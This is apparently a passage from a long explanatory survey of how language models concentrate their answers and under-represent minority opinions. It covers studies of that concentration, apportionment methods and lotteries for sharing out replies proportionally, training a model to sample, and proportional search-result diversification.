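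They also repeated 100 pairs of a person and a question 50 times each, and 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. A real person would probably repeat their answer too, so this isn't a fault in itself, but differences between the 100 people should then have produced the spread of public opinion, and they didn't. Drawing the descriptions from real people who had answered each question left the error at 0.48. Varying the wording and the order of the options between calls cut it to 0.36, still well above the error from asking for percentages.

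*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had already reported this gap. The average error was 0.23 for percentages stated by GPT-4 and 0.55 for its *token-level* probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigns to the option letters just before answering. Giving every option an equal share would have had an error of 0.36. GPT-4 could therefore describe a group's opinions more accurately than an even split did, but its own answers would have been much less accurate than an even split.

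Stated and token-level shares can differ even on which answer comes first. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared them for three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The top answer differed on 37% of the questions. The stated shares were slightly more even than people's answers, with an entropy of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.77 for people. The token-level shares were far more concentrated, with an entropy between 0.17 and 0.51, depending on the model.

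A model whose percentages are too even can look accurate. One of the three models, OLMo 3.1 32B, got its second-best score on Mongolia, out of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian answers being almost evenly spread. A model can therefore score well when evaluated on the percentages it gives, even if it doesn't know the population well and its users would rarely see a minority answer.

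In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used 59 Pew questions about the economy to compare models before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. To measure sampled answers, they had the models answer interview questions in free text, and a second model matched each reply to a survey option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey results, for the public as a whole and six groups within it.

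| Model | Sampled, before | Sampled, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the sampled answers much worse in every case, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 for the assistants. It improved the stated percentages for two of the three assistants. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the most accurate estimates, with an error of 0.142, but its base model isn't public. The base models weren't especially good samplers either, and beat an even split, which would have had an error of 0.271, in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

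Getting the shares right on each question is not enough to reproduce a population, because a model must also match how answers to different questions go together, such as support for one policy going with opposition to another. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model, Phi-3, reproduced these patterns. Neither describing a group in the prompt nor fine-tuning on text by its members made the model reproduce them.

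### What "majority-default collapse" measures

*Demographic Pluralism* found similar concentration across many countries. It tested four open models with 4 to 15 billion parameters on GlobalOpinionQA and VITAL, the two collections of survey questions that often have no clear majority answer. When the prompt named only a country, the models put too much probability on one option and too little on others that many people had chosen. On one question from Pakistan, the most popular answer had only 30% support, but a model still concentrated its probability on a single option.

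The paper's alternative generates several viewpoints for each of many demographic groups, gets answer probabilities for each viewpoint, and averages them. This lowered the error for all four models on both datasets. The improvement was largest on questions without a clear majority.

Despite its name, majority-default collapse can occur when the model concentrates on an option that only a minority chose. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper lists a temperature of 0.1 among its settings. If that temperature applies to the measured probabilities, it raises their odds to the tenth power, and part of the collapse comes from the measurement.

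### One word from 105 models

These studies mostly use small or older models. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) covers 105 models from more than twenty labs, including models as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh sent each model 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", and asked for one-word replies. He repeated each request eight times in separate conversations, at a requested temperature of 1, and counted exact word matches, so no other model had to judge which answers were similar.

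In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. *Oak* made up 95% of the replies for trees, and *hammer* made up 95% for tools. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46% of the replies were *serendipity*. The 87 models from major labs were slightly more concentrated than the whole panel, so small models weren't the cause. Each model's own answers also varied little. In eight tries, GPT-6.1 Sol gave an average of 1.7 different words, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 1.5.

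Parikh could compare the models' replies with human answers for 20 of the categories. American undergraduates had listed examples of each category in a study from about 2004, and he used the first example each student gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. The models' replies were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

The second most popular human answers were the most underrepresented. *Orange* was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it appears in only 3 of 828 model replies, when a proportional share would be about 116. D'Hondt can't explain the difference, even if it is applied separately to each model's eight replies. Orange's quota would then be 1.12 replies per model, and D'Hondt never gives a group less than its quota rounded down, so every model would have named an orange at least once, for a total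 of about 100. Winner-take-all would have given orange none, which is much closer to the actual 3.

The census is useful mainly because it measures how concentrated answers are when many are equally correct. It doesn't show that the models were unfair to people who like oranges, because naming a typical fruit isn't a vote and nobody had asked the models to represent American students.

One-word replies might exaggerate the effect, but Parikh found nearly the same favourites when he removed the length limit. The exceptions were mostly names, where the limit favoured *Picasso* over *Vincent van Gogh*. Models' longer writing is also less varied than people's. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and model contributions to public debates. In one collection, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of models'. Even when asked for diverse arguments,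 a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human ones.

### Whose favourite do the models choose?

The models often concentrate on an answer other than the most popular human one, so their concentration isn't always majority bias. For 14 of the categories, Parikh had the complete human results and could count one vote per model. The models' top answer matched the students' in only 5 of the 14. In the other nine, the models' top answer was one that fewer students had given. Still, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had given.

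For countries, two thirds of the students named the United States, their own country. The models named it twice in 820 replies and mostly chose Japan, France or Canada. Both a proportional system and winner-take-all would have given the United States most of the replies.

A newer model does the same on political questions. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked GPT-6 Sol eight questions from two national surveys in South Korea, each reduced to a choice between two positions. The table gives the share choosing the position that most Koreans preferred. The model's figures are from a version of the test that didn't ask it to play a particular person.

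| Position preferred by most Koreans | Koreans | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68% | 100% |
| Penalties before voluntary action on the environment | 54% | 18% |
| Adapting to climate change before changing energy sources | 70% | 1% |
| Renewable energy technology before recycling technology | 51% | 100% |
| Flexible work before higher parental leave pay | 61% | 100% |
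| More childcare support before a better curriculum | 58% | 100% |
| Tax benefits before cash for families | 56% | 0% |
| Easier housing loans before reserved housing for families | 53% | 49% |

For 100 replies, D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder would all reproduce the middle column, while winner-take-all would give the majority 100% in every row. GPT-6 Sol did the latter in four rows, favored the minority in three, and split its replies almost evenly in one. On climate strategy, the 30% minority got 99% of the replies.

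The average error does not show this difference. GPT-6 Sol's shares differ from the Korean ones by 41 percentage points on average, and pure winner-take-all shares would also differ by 41 points. A reader who saw only the average error could therefore mistake a model with strong preferences of its own for one that always sides with the majority.

Jang, Min and colleagues ran this test at a temperature of zero, where any model is expected to give near-unanimous answers. The rows are therefore better evidence of which side GPT-6 Sol favors than of how strongly it does so. But the mismatch persisted at higher temperatures. When the researchers had the model play 640 Koreans of different ages, regions and education levels, its answers were off by an average of 31 points at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the six models they tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5, were off by 23 to 31 points.

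Majority bias describes only part of what models do. When a prompt states the shares, the model usually favours the option with the larger share. When it doesn't, the option the model favours depends on its training and may be the choice of a majority or a minority. Models often learn which options are more popular. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that, in a simulated shopping survey, several models reproduced the relative appeal of different brands and promotions well but lost most of the variation between people. Small groups are therefore likely to be underrepresented, though large groups can be too.

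### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

Models' answers start to narrow during *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example replies. This happens before developers use rewards or preference data, so maximizing a reward cannot be the only cause. Researchers could test each stage separately in two families of open models because the developers published a copy of the model after every stage. Jang, Kim and Lee measured how far OLMo 2 7B's answers were from stated shares, and Parikh measured how often OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer in his census.

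| After this stage | OLMo 2 7B: distance from stated shares | OLMo 3.1 32B: replies matching the models' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.236 | 23% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 54% |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.411 | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 57% |

In the second column, supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 40% of the total rise, and preference optimization for slightly more. In the third, it accounts for nearly all of the rise. The two studies don't really conflict, because one tests whether a model can follow given shares and the other tests whether it agrees with other models.

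Results from other models suggest that supervised fine-tuning plays a role. Mistral 7B's public description mentions this stage but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its distance from stated shares still rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the assistant. Extra training in general doesn't seem to be responsible. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, without instructions, had a distance of 0.17, close to the base model's 0.20, while the assistant version reached 0.54.

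Base models need different prompts from assistants, which could distort these comparisons. Jang, Kim and Lee checked this for OLMo 2 by keeping the prompt fixed and gradually adding to the base model the changes made by supervised fine-tuning. The error still rose, from 0.236 to 0.317. In Parikh's test, some of the change came from the model learning to give a proper answer. But the base models already ranked the eventual favourite first among the models' top answers in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Pre-training seems to supply much of the ranking, and fine-tuning makes the model follow it more consistently.

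Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward the majority, because its loss is lowest when the model gives each reply as often as the training examples do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that a model's diversity must approach that of its examples as this loss approaches its minimum. If 30% of the examples gave a minority answer, a model that had fully learned them would give it 30% of the time. Narrow answers after this stage therefore suggest that either the examples were narrow or the model hadn't fully learned their distribution.

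The case of *serendipity* weakly supports the first explanation. OLMo 3.1 32B chose the word in none of 199 tries before supervised fine-tuning and in 27 of 198 afterwards. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples, but some of those examples include an artificial tool that returns random words, and it returned *serendipity* more often than any other. Parikh treats this as a correlation and hasn't tested whether removing those examples would change the answer.

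Preference training may still reduce diversity a lot. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites earlier work in which diversity fell at every stage, from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization. But Parikh found that in a third family, Tülu 3, the later stages moved answers slightly away from the common favourites. Each stage also starts from the model produced by the previous one, so these results can't show what preference training would do on its own.

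Settings chosen after training also matter. Of the 25 models in the census whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with the company's default setting than with reasoning off.

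## Can a lottery give small groups their share?

In the running example, E is due 0.41 of a reply in every list of ten, but D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder give it none every time. After 100 lists it is 41 replies short. Gölz and colleagues point out the same fault in legislatures, where a state with a steady quota of 1.5 seats might get one seat at every apportionment and so receive only two thirds of what it is due.

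Under fixed rules, tiny differences can also decide whole outputs. After the 2020 census, New York was entitled to 26.56 seats in the House of Representatives and received 26. It would have kept its 27th seat if the census had counted 89 more residents, in a state of 20.2 million. Minnesota won the seat instead, by a margin of 26 people, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Minnesota Won New York's Seat by Counting an Extra 26 People* (2021). In the running example, D would also replace C in every list under largest remainder if two people switched from C to D.

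A lottery can avoid both problems. It could give New York 27 seats with 56% probability and 26 otherwise, for an average of 26.56. Gölz and colleagues calculate that under this lottery, 89 more residents would have raised the state's average by about 0.0001 of a seat. A lottery has *ex ante proportionality* if every group's expected number of outputs equals its quota.

### Ten separate draws, or one coordinated draw

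The simplest such lottery draws each reply separately, with an 82.4% chance of A, a 4.7% chance of B and so on. A model would do this by itself if its probabilities matched the population's shares. Each group gets its share on average, but individual lists of ten replies vary a lot. The chance that all ten replies go to A is 0.824¹⁰, or 14%. A group with 10% support is due one reply in ten, but the chance that it gets none is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

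In 2004 the mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed a lottery that coordinates the draws. It has four steps:

1. Put the groups in a random order.
2. Lay their quotas end to end on a number line, as intervals.
3. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and shift the whole row to the right by U.
4. Give each group one output for every whole number inside its interval.

Suppose step 1 happens to leave the groups in alphabetical order and U is 0.5.

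| Answer | Quota | Interval after the shift | Whole numbers inside | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.24 | 0.50 to 8.74 | 1 to 8 | 8 |
| B | 0.47 | 8.74 to 9.21 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 9.21 to 9.66 | none | 0 |
| D | 0.43 | 9.66 to 10.09 | 10 | 1 |
| E | 0.41 | 10.09 to 10.50 | none | 0 |

Whole numbers are one unit apart, so an interval of length 8.24 always contains eight or nine of them, and an interval of length 0.41 contains one or none. Every group therefore gets its quota rounded up or down, whatever U is. The random shift makes E's interval contain a whole number 41% of the time, so E gets its quota on average. The full row is ten units long, so it always contains exactly ten whole numbers.

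The shuffle in step 1 matters because neighbours affect each other. In alphabetical order, B and C can never both get a reply, since their intervals together are only 0.92 long.

| | Ten separate draws | Grimmett's method |
|---|---|---|
| A's average number of replies | 8.24 | 8.24 |
| A gets all ten | 14% | never |
| A gets seven or fewer | 25% | never |
| B gets none | 62% | 53% |
| A group with 10% support gets none | 35% | never |

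Coordination helps B only a little, because B's share is half a reply and even a perfect lottery can only give out whole replies. Coordination helps groups entitled to a whole reply much more, and it guarantees that at least one reply in ten goes to a group other than A.

A lottery that looks fair can still be biased. Suppose three groups with fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 compete for two leftover outputs. Each group gets a coin toss weighted by its fraction, and the lottery starts again whenever the number of winners isn't two. *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) shows that the third group then gets an output about 5% of the time, when it should be 20%. The restarts discard most of the tosses that the third group wins.

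### Keeping every answer when the list grows

Grimmett's method is also subject to the Alabama paradox, because lengthening the list can remove an answer. For example, four answers might have shares of 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. For two outputs, the method sometimes picks the two smaller answers. For three outputs, each of the larger answers has a quota of exactly one, so both must appear, and only one of the smaller answers can stay.

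Gölz and colleagues designed *cumulative rounding* to prevent this. It holds a lottery for each reply, in which A has an 82.4% chance, but links the lotteries so that after any number of replies, each group's total equals its quota so far, rounded up or down. Adding replies never changes the earlier ones, so the method is house monotone in every outcome, not just on average.

The linking builds on an older technique called pipage rounding. Aziz, in *Randomized Apportionment Methods for Exact Proportional Representation*, illustrates it with three groups whose quotas are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, competing for two seats. The technique moves an amount between two of the fractions until one is a whole number. So 0.3 and 0.8 become either 0.1 and 1, with probability 7/9, or 1 and 0.1, with probability 2/9. Those probabilities keep the averages at 0.3 and 0.8. The remaining 0.1 then goes through the same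 step with the third group's 0.9. Cumulative rounding runs this procedure on a network with one copy of all the groups for each reply. Extra links between the copies make a group that wins early less likely to win again soon.

In the running example, this guarantees B at least one of the first 22 replies and exactly 47 of the first 1,000. Gölz and colleagues' reasoning also implies that any 43 replies in a row include at least one B. If each reply were drawn separately, a given run of 43 would have no B 13% of the time.

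Gölz and colleagues apply cumulative rounding to a proposal for the European Commission, which has one member from each of the European Union's 27 countries. Two political scientists suggested having only 15 commissioners and holding a weighted lottery every five years to decide which countries send one. In a simulation with independent lotteries, it took 150 years to reach a 99% chance that every country had had a turn. Cumulative rounding would guarantee each country a turn within 55 years.

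### What no lottery can guarantee

Once the random numbers are fixed, a lottery is a deterministic method for turning shares into whole numbers. No deterministic method satisfies both the quota rule and population monotonicity, so no lottery can satisfy both in every outcome. The expected outputs do satisfy both, because they equal the quotas, and a growing group's quota can't fall while a shrinking group's rises.

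Gölz and colleagues also found that a lottery can be population monotone in every outcome if it doesn't have to follow the quota rule. The lottery works as if each group had a bell that rings at random moments, at an average rate proportional to the group's size. The first ten rings decide the ten replies. If the operator reuses the same random rings when the shares change, a growing group's rings all come earlier, so it can't lose a reply to a group that has shrunk. The results have exactly the same probabilities as ten separate draws, so separate draws can be made population monotone this way. However, A can still get all ten replies. When they wrote, it was not known whether a population monotone lottery could also respect lower quota alone or upper quota alone.

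*New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* (Cembrano, Correa and colleagues, 2024) describes every lottery that combines ex ante proportionality, the quota rule and house monotonicity. It represents a schedule of replies as a flow through a network, where each reply is one unit of flow that goes to one group. Limits on the flow keep each group's running total between its quota rounded down and its quota rounded up. Giving every group its exact share of every reply is a fractional flow that fits within those limits, and the paper proves that this flow is a weighted average of whole-number schedules. Drawing one of these schedules, with the weights as probabilities, gives a lottery with all three properties, and every such lottery arises this way, up to as many outputs as there are people.

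The flow description lets a developer add further requirements, as long as they can also be written as limits on the flow. It also shows how many future replies the lottery must take into account. The worst cases have one group with almost everyone in it and several tiny groups, as in the running example. Even then, the paper's bound means that choosing the first ten replies requires considering at most 25 further replies.

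Another solution, from Cembrano and colleagues, is to let the total vary. Each group gets its quota rounded down, plus one more output with a probability equal to the quota's fractional part. With careful use of the random numbers, this satisfies the quota rule, population monotonicity and ex ante proportionality together. For the House of Representatives, the total would be within nine seats of 435 with 95% probability. A legislature might not accept this variation, but a list of suggestions needn't have exactly ten items. In the running example, it would have between eight and thirteen.

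Choosing at random between existing methods is less promising. Tossing a coin between D'Hondt and Adams works well in the running example, giving A an average of eight replies and each small group an average of half a reply. But the paper shows that, in the worst case, a random mix of methods that each use a fixed rounding point can miss a quota by about half of all the outputs.

### When several groups belong together

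Proportional averages don't determine how often related groups win together. *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (Correa, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary parliament with 11 seats, three left-wing parties and three right-wing ones. The left has 35% of the votes, and under Grimmett's method with a fixed order of parties it has no chance of a majority. If 60 of the 1,100 voters then move from the left to the right, the left's chance of a majority rises to 10%.

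The same could happen with answers. B and C might be two versions of one objection, and a reader might need to see both to take it seriously. Under Grimmett's method, their chance of appearing together could rise because the objection had lost supporters.

The statistician Michael Sampford published a method in 1967 that avoids this. Like largest remainder, it first gives every group its quota rounded down, which leaves two replies to assign in the running example. It draws the first winner in proportion to the leftover fractions p, and the second in proportion to p/(1 − p). If the same group wins twice, both draws start again. Unlike the coin tosses above, this gives every group exactly the right chance. Every pair of groups can also win together, with chances ranging from 5% for A and E to 14% for B and C.

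Correa and colleagues proved a limited version of the guarantee and conjectured a broader one, which Aziz and colleagues have now proved. Under it, if no group in a set loses share and no group outside the set gains any, the set's chance of getting at least two outputs, or any other number, never falls. Aziz and colleagues also found that with seven or more groups, no lottery that satisfies the quota rule and ex ante proportionality can extend this guarantee to every comparison between a set whose shares grow and one whose shares shrink while the remaining groups' shares change freely.

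Sampford's method suits a list of fixed length. It isn't house monotone, because in the example with four answers it can also pick the two smaller ones. Cumulative rounding is better for a list that may grow.

### Making the draw outside the model

All of these lotteries need a reliable source of randomness, and current chat models are a poor one, even when the prompt states the shares. Forbidding the usual answer doesn't help. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to give its most frequent random value, it avoided that value but favoured another instead. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when each sample came from a separate conversation. The models did somewhat better when their earlier samples were visible to them.

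A model can run code to get a random number, or imitate a random number generator step by step. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), the strongest models do this fairly well. But programmers often fix a generator's starting value, or *seed*, so that results are repeatable, and a model that copies this habit will get the same "random" number every time. A model that imitates a generator also has to carry the generator's state from one call to the next. According to the paper, both approaches are too inefficient for a system that must sample often.

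Keeping the model out of the draw is simpler. Ordinary software can store the shares and run the lottery, so the model only has to write the selected answer. But someone must first list the answers and measure their support, which is realistic for a known controversy but much less so for an unexpected question.

The coordination can also happen inside the software that picks the model's words. In *Arithmetic Sampling*, Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022) divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible text and each as long as that text's probability. A number between 0 and 1 then picks out one text. Using ten evenly spaced numbers, all shifted by the same random amount, would be Grimmett's method with texts in place of groups. Arithmetic sampling keeps averages correct, and it more than halved the random variation in one measure of translation quality. Amballa, Parashar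 and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, found that it produced more varied texts than ordinary sampling with no significant extra computation.

Neither paper deals with opinions, and the method would have limits if applied to them. It reproduces the model's own probabilities, so a model that gives answer A 99.99% of the time would still do so. The quota rule would also hold only for texts next to each other on the line, such as those with the same opening words, and different wordings of answer B may be far apart.

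### Training a model to sample

If the model's probabilities are the problem, developers can try to correct them through training. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Sample What You Say* with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model that could usually name the distribution a prompt described but couldn't sample from it. When a prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

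The training used a common form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of 64 replies. Each reply gets a reward, the software subtracts the group's average, and training makes replies with a positive result more likely. But proportionality is a property of the whole group. If every reply gets the group's score as its reward, subtracting the average leaves zero for all of them, and the model learns nothing.

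Their solution, the *witness advantage*, scores each reply by how rare its answer is in the rest of the group:

reward = 2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other 63 replies).

Suppose the targets match the running example, and the group contains 62 As, one B and one C. For each A, the other replies are 96.8% A, so the reward is 2 × (0.824 − 0.968), or −0.29. No other reply is B, so B's reward is 2 × 0.047, or +0.09, and C's is almost the same. After the software subtracts the average reward, A's result is slightly negative and B's and C's are clearly positive, so training moves probability from A to B and C.

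Arabi and colleagues prove that, before the average is subtracted, the expected update reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target. Subtracting the average adds a slight push toward giving fewer different answers. With 64 replies and a sufficiently flexible model, this push moves the final result by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

The size of the reward matters for very small groups. The researchers also tried a version in which the reward showed only whether an answer was too common or too rare, not by how much. For an answer with a target below about 1.6%, that signal depends only on whether the answer appeared at all in the other 63 replies. An answer with a target of 0.1% would therefore keep growing until it made up about 1.1% of replies.

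The next table gives results for 100 distributions from five families that the model hadn't seen in training. The error is the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. MMLU and IFEval are standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following.

| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Asking the model to write out probabilities | 0.518 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
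| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the target shares | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

An error of 0.376 is still large. The method's main advantage over supervised training here is that it leaves the model's other abilities intact. Supervised training was more accurate on new settings of familiar families, with an error of 0.094 against the method's 0.161.

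The results were much better for tasks that resemble allocating answers. After training on survey questions with stated national shares and on draws from urns, the model's error on new prompts of both kinds was 0.04 or less, while the best temperature left it at 0.25. Training removed 56% to 69% of the error when the prompt didn't state the shares and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country. Training also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points. Each training run took one to three hours on one graphics processor.

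The experiments used a small model and questions with a fixed set of answers, and the researchers leave free-form text for later work. The reward formula also implies a problem for models that have already collapsed. If all 64 replies are A, they all get the same reward, and subtracting the average once again leaves the model nothing to learn from. A model as one-sided as GPT-4o would almost never produce a 30% option among its 64 replies.

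Even if the training worked perfectly, the model would draw each reply independently. One in seven lists of ten replies would still contain only A, unless other software coordinated the draws.

### What a lottery costs

Separate draws need no communication between servers, but coordinating draws across users requires a shared record of how many replies the system has given to a question. To coordinate them, the system must also recognise when differently worded prompts contain the same question. The calculation is manageable. The time it takes grows with the square of the number of replies planned, but in the running example the schedule can restart after every 1,000 replies, when every group has exactly its share.

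Coordination is hardly worth the trouble for popular questions. Over a million separate draws, B is due 47,000 replies, and its actual count would typically be off by about 210, or less than 0.5%. With only ten draws, the number of replies B gets depends far more on chance than on its share. Coordination is therefore most useful for single lists, small sets of reward models and questions that few people ask.

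Cumulative rounding also makes a lottery easier to check. A user who receives answer A can't tell whether a lottery took place, so an auditor needs records. With separate draws, a fair system would leave E out of 100 replies in a row about 1.5% of the time, so such a long absence is strong evidence of a fault but not proof. Under cumulative rounding, E must appear in the first 25 replies, so its absence from them would prove a fault.

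An operator could also cheat by repeating a draw until it liked the result. If it had to publish an encrypted copy of the seed beforehand and the key afterwards, anyone could rerun the lottery. Gölz and colleagues warn that a state might similarly exploit corrections to the data by understating its population and revealing the true figure only if the draw made that worthwhile. Population-monotone methods remove that incentive, provided that any correction reuses the original random numbers.

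People may also dislike having chance decide. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that randomized procedures have often met resistance, but they see attitudes changing as more countries use citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot.

The most serious objection is that having a fair chance of an answer doesn't mean getting it. Suppose the 1,000 people in the running example each ask the question once, and the system has no information about who prefers what. If it always answers A, 824 people get the answer they prefer. If it draws answers in proportion to the shares, about 687 do, because about 145 of A's supporters lose their preferred answer and only about eight other people gain theirs. The proportional lottery is therefore clearly worse than winner-take-all at giving each person the answer they want.

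The lottery makes more sense when each output serves everyone, as in a list that all readers see or a set of reward models. Even then, E has only a 41% chance of a place, so 59% of lists omit it and their readers learn nothing about it. The stakes are higher with reward models, because a single draw affects every reply until the developer retrains the model. A developer could guarantee E a place in at least one of any five consecutive sets by drawing a new set of ten at each retraining and linking the draws by cumulative rounding.

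## How can a list or a series of replies be shared out fairly?

A house-monotone method sets the order of the outputs as well as their number. The order matters when people read from the top and stop partway, and when nobody knows in advance how many replies a system will give.

| Method | Places 1 to 10 in the running example | First place for B, C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | A A A A A A A A A A | 18th, 20th, 22nd, 24th |
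| Sainte-Laguë | A A A A A A A A A B | 10th, 11th, 13th, 14th |
| Quota method | A A A A A B A A A A | 6th, 12th, 18th, 23rd |
| Adams | A B C D E A A A A A | 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 5th |

Jones and colleagues cite a result about queues that helps explain the pattern. If each group earns replies at a steady rate set by its share, A earns one every 1.2 places and B earns one every 21.3. Adams orders the replies by when a group starts earning them, D'Hondt by when it finishes, and Sainte-Laguë by when it is halfway. B is halfway to its first reply after 10.6 places, while A is halfway to its ninth after 10.3 and to its tenth after 11.5, so Sainte-Laguë puts B tenth. Under D'Hondt, a group must earn a whole reply before it gets one, which delays A by about one place and B by more than twenty.

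The quota method gives B a place sooner than Sainte-Laguë does because A can't exceed its upper quota, which is five in a list of six. It then gives C, D and E places later than Sainte-Laguë does.

The order can decide who gets anything. After Northern Ireland's 2022 election, seven ministries remained once the parties had filled the two top posts and given the justice ministry to the Alliance Party. Jones and colleagues set out how, under D'Hondt, Sinn Féin chose first, third and sixth, the Democratic Unionists second and fourth, the Ulster Unionists fifth and Alliance seventh. The Social Democratic and Labour Party, with 8 of the 90 seats, got none. Rerunning the calculation with Sainte-Laguë gives that party the sixth choice and leaves Sinn Féin with two ministries.

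A fixed-length list doesn't have to appear in the order in which the method filled it. If the ten replies appear in Sainte-Laguë order, someone who reads the first nine sees only A. Shuffling them doesn't change the totals, and it gives B an even chance of appearing in the first five.

### Search results as seats

*Diversity by Proportionality* (Dang and Croft, 2012) used the Sainte-Laguë method to decide which web pages a search engine shows. It seems to be the first work to fill a computer system's list of outputs by a classical apportionment method. In its example, 90% of the documents about the query "java" concern the programming language and 10% concern the island. Dang and Croft argued that a list of ten with nine documents on programming and one on the island represents the whole collection better than a list with five of each. Most earlier work on varied search results had tried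 to avoid repetition instead.

They treat each place in the list as a seat, each meaning of the query as a party, and its popularity as votes. Sainte-Laguë and D'Hondt both give nine places to programming and one to the island, so the bias shows only in the order. The island comes fifth or sixth under Sainte-Laguë, depending on the tie-break, and ninth or tenth under D'Hondt.

Their simpler algorithm, PM-1, assigns every document to the one topic it fits best. When a topic wins a place, its best remaining document fills it. PM-2 allows for documents that cover several topics:

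1. Compute each topic's Sainte-Laguë quotient and give the next place to the topic with the highest one.
2. Score every remaining document. The score is λ times the winning topic's quotient times the document's relevance to that topic, plus (1 − λ) times the sum of the same products for the other topics. The document with the highest score fills the place.
3. Divide the place among the topics in proportion to the document's relevance to each.

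The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the winning topic counts. If a document's relevance is 0.6 to one topic and 0.2 to another, the first topic has used 0.75 of a place and the second 0.25. A chatbot could use the same method to count a reply that sets out two views, which the classical methods cannot do.

Dang and Croft also needed a measure of success. Political scientists usually penalize a party's surplus seats as well as its missing ones. In search, a document can serve two topics at once, so extra coverage of one topic needn't reduce coverage of another. Dang and Croft's measure therefore adds up the squares of the topics' shortfalls and ignores any surplus. It then adds half the square of the number of irrelevant documents, and rescales the result so that a perfect list scores 1 and a list with nothing relevant scores 0.

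When each output counts for only one group, ignoring surpluses does no harm in principle, because A's surplus is always a shortfall for other groups. Squaring is a bigger problem, because four groups that each miss less than half a reply barely affect the score, even though together they have lost every reply they were due. In the running example, ten A replies score 0.993, compared with 0.995 for Sainte-Laguë's list and 0.997 for largest remainder's. Anyone who used this measure to test a chatbot for majority bias would probably find none.

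### What the search experiments tested

The experiments ran 98 queries from two years of a public web-search benchmark on a collection of about 50 million pages. Each method reordered the top 50 documents from an ordinary search. The figures average the proportionality score over the first 20 places, so they reflect early places as well as final totals. xQuAD was a leading earlier method that penalizes repetition.

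| Method | Topics listed by the benchmark's assessors | Topics suggested by a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| xQuAD | 0.453 | 0.424 |
| PM-1 | 0.446 | 0.407 |
| PM-2 | 0.477 | 0.470 |

PM-2 was significantly better than the others on both sets of topics. It also did best on most of the older measures, which reward variety and penalize repetition, so aiming for proportion didn't make the lists more repetitive.

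But the benchmark didn't record how popular each topic was, so Dang and Croft treated all of a query's topics as equally popular. When shares are equal and each document belongs to one topic, Sainte-Laguë and D'Hondt both take the topics in turn. The results are good evidence for allocating places by topic, but they don't cover uneven splits like 90/10 or support one apportionment method over another.

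The approach also depended on having relevant documents for each topic. When the first search had found documents on fewer than half of a query's topics, PM-1 and PM-2 worsened the results for more queries than they improved. Topics with no relevant documents still received places, and irrelevant documents filled them. A chatbot could have the same problem if it reserved one reply in ten for a view that its model can only express badly.

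Sarwar, Addanki and colleagues (2020) point out in *Search Result Diversification with Guarantee of Topic Proportionality* that PM-2 doesn't guarantee proportionality and may leave out less popular topics. They cite other tests by Dang and Croft in which it covered relatively few of them. But in the 2012 tests, its coverage was about as good as xQuAD's or better, so the problem seems to depend on how the system identifies topics.

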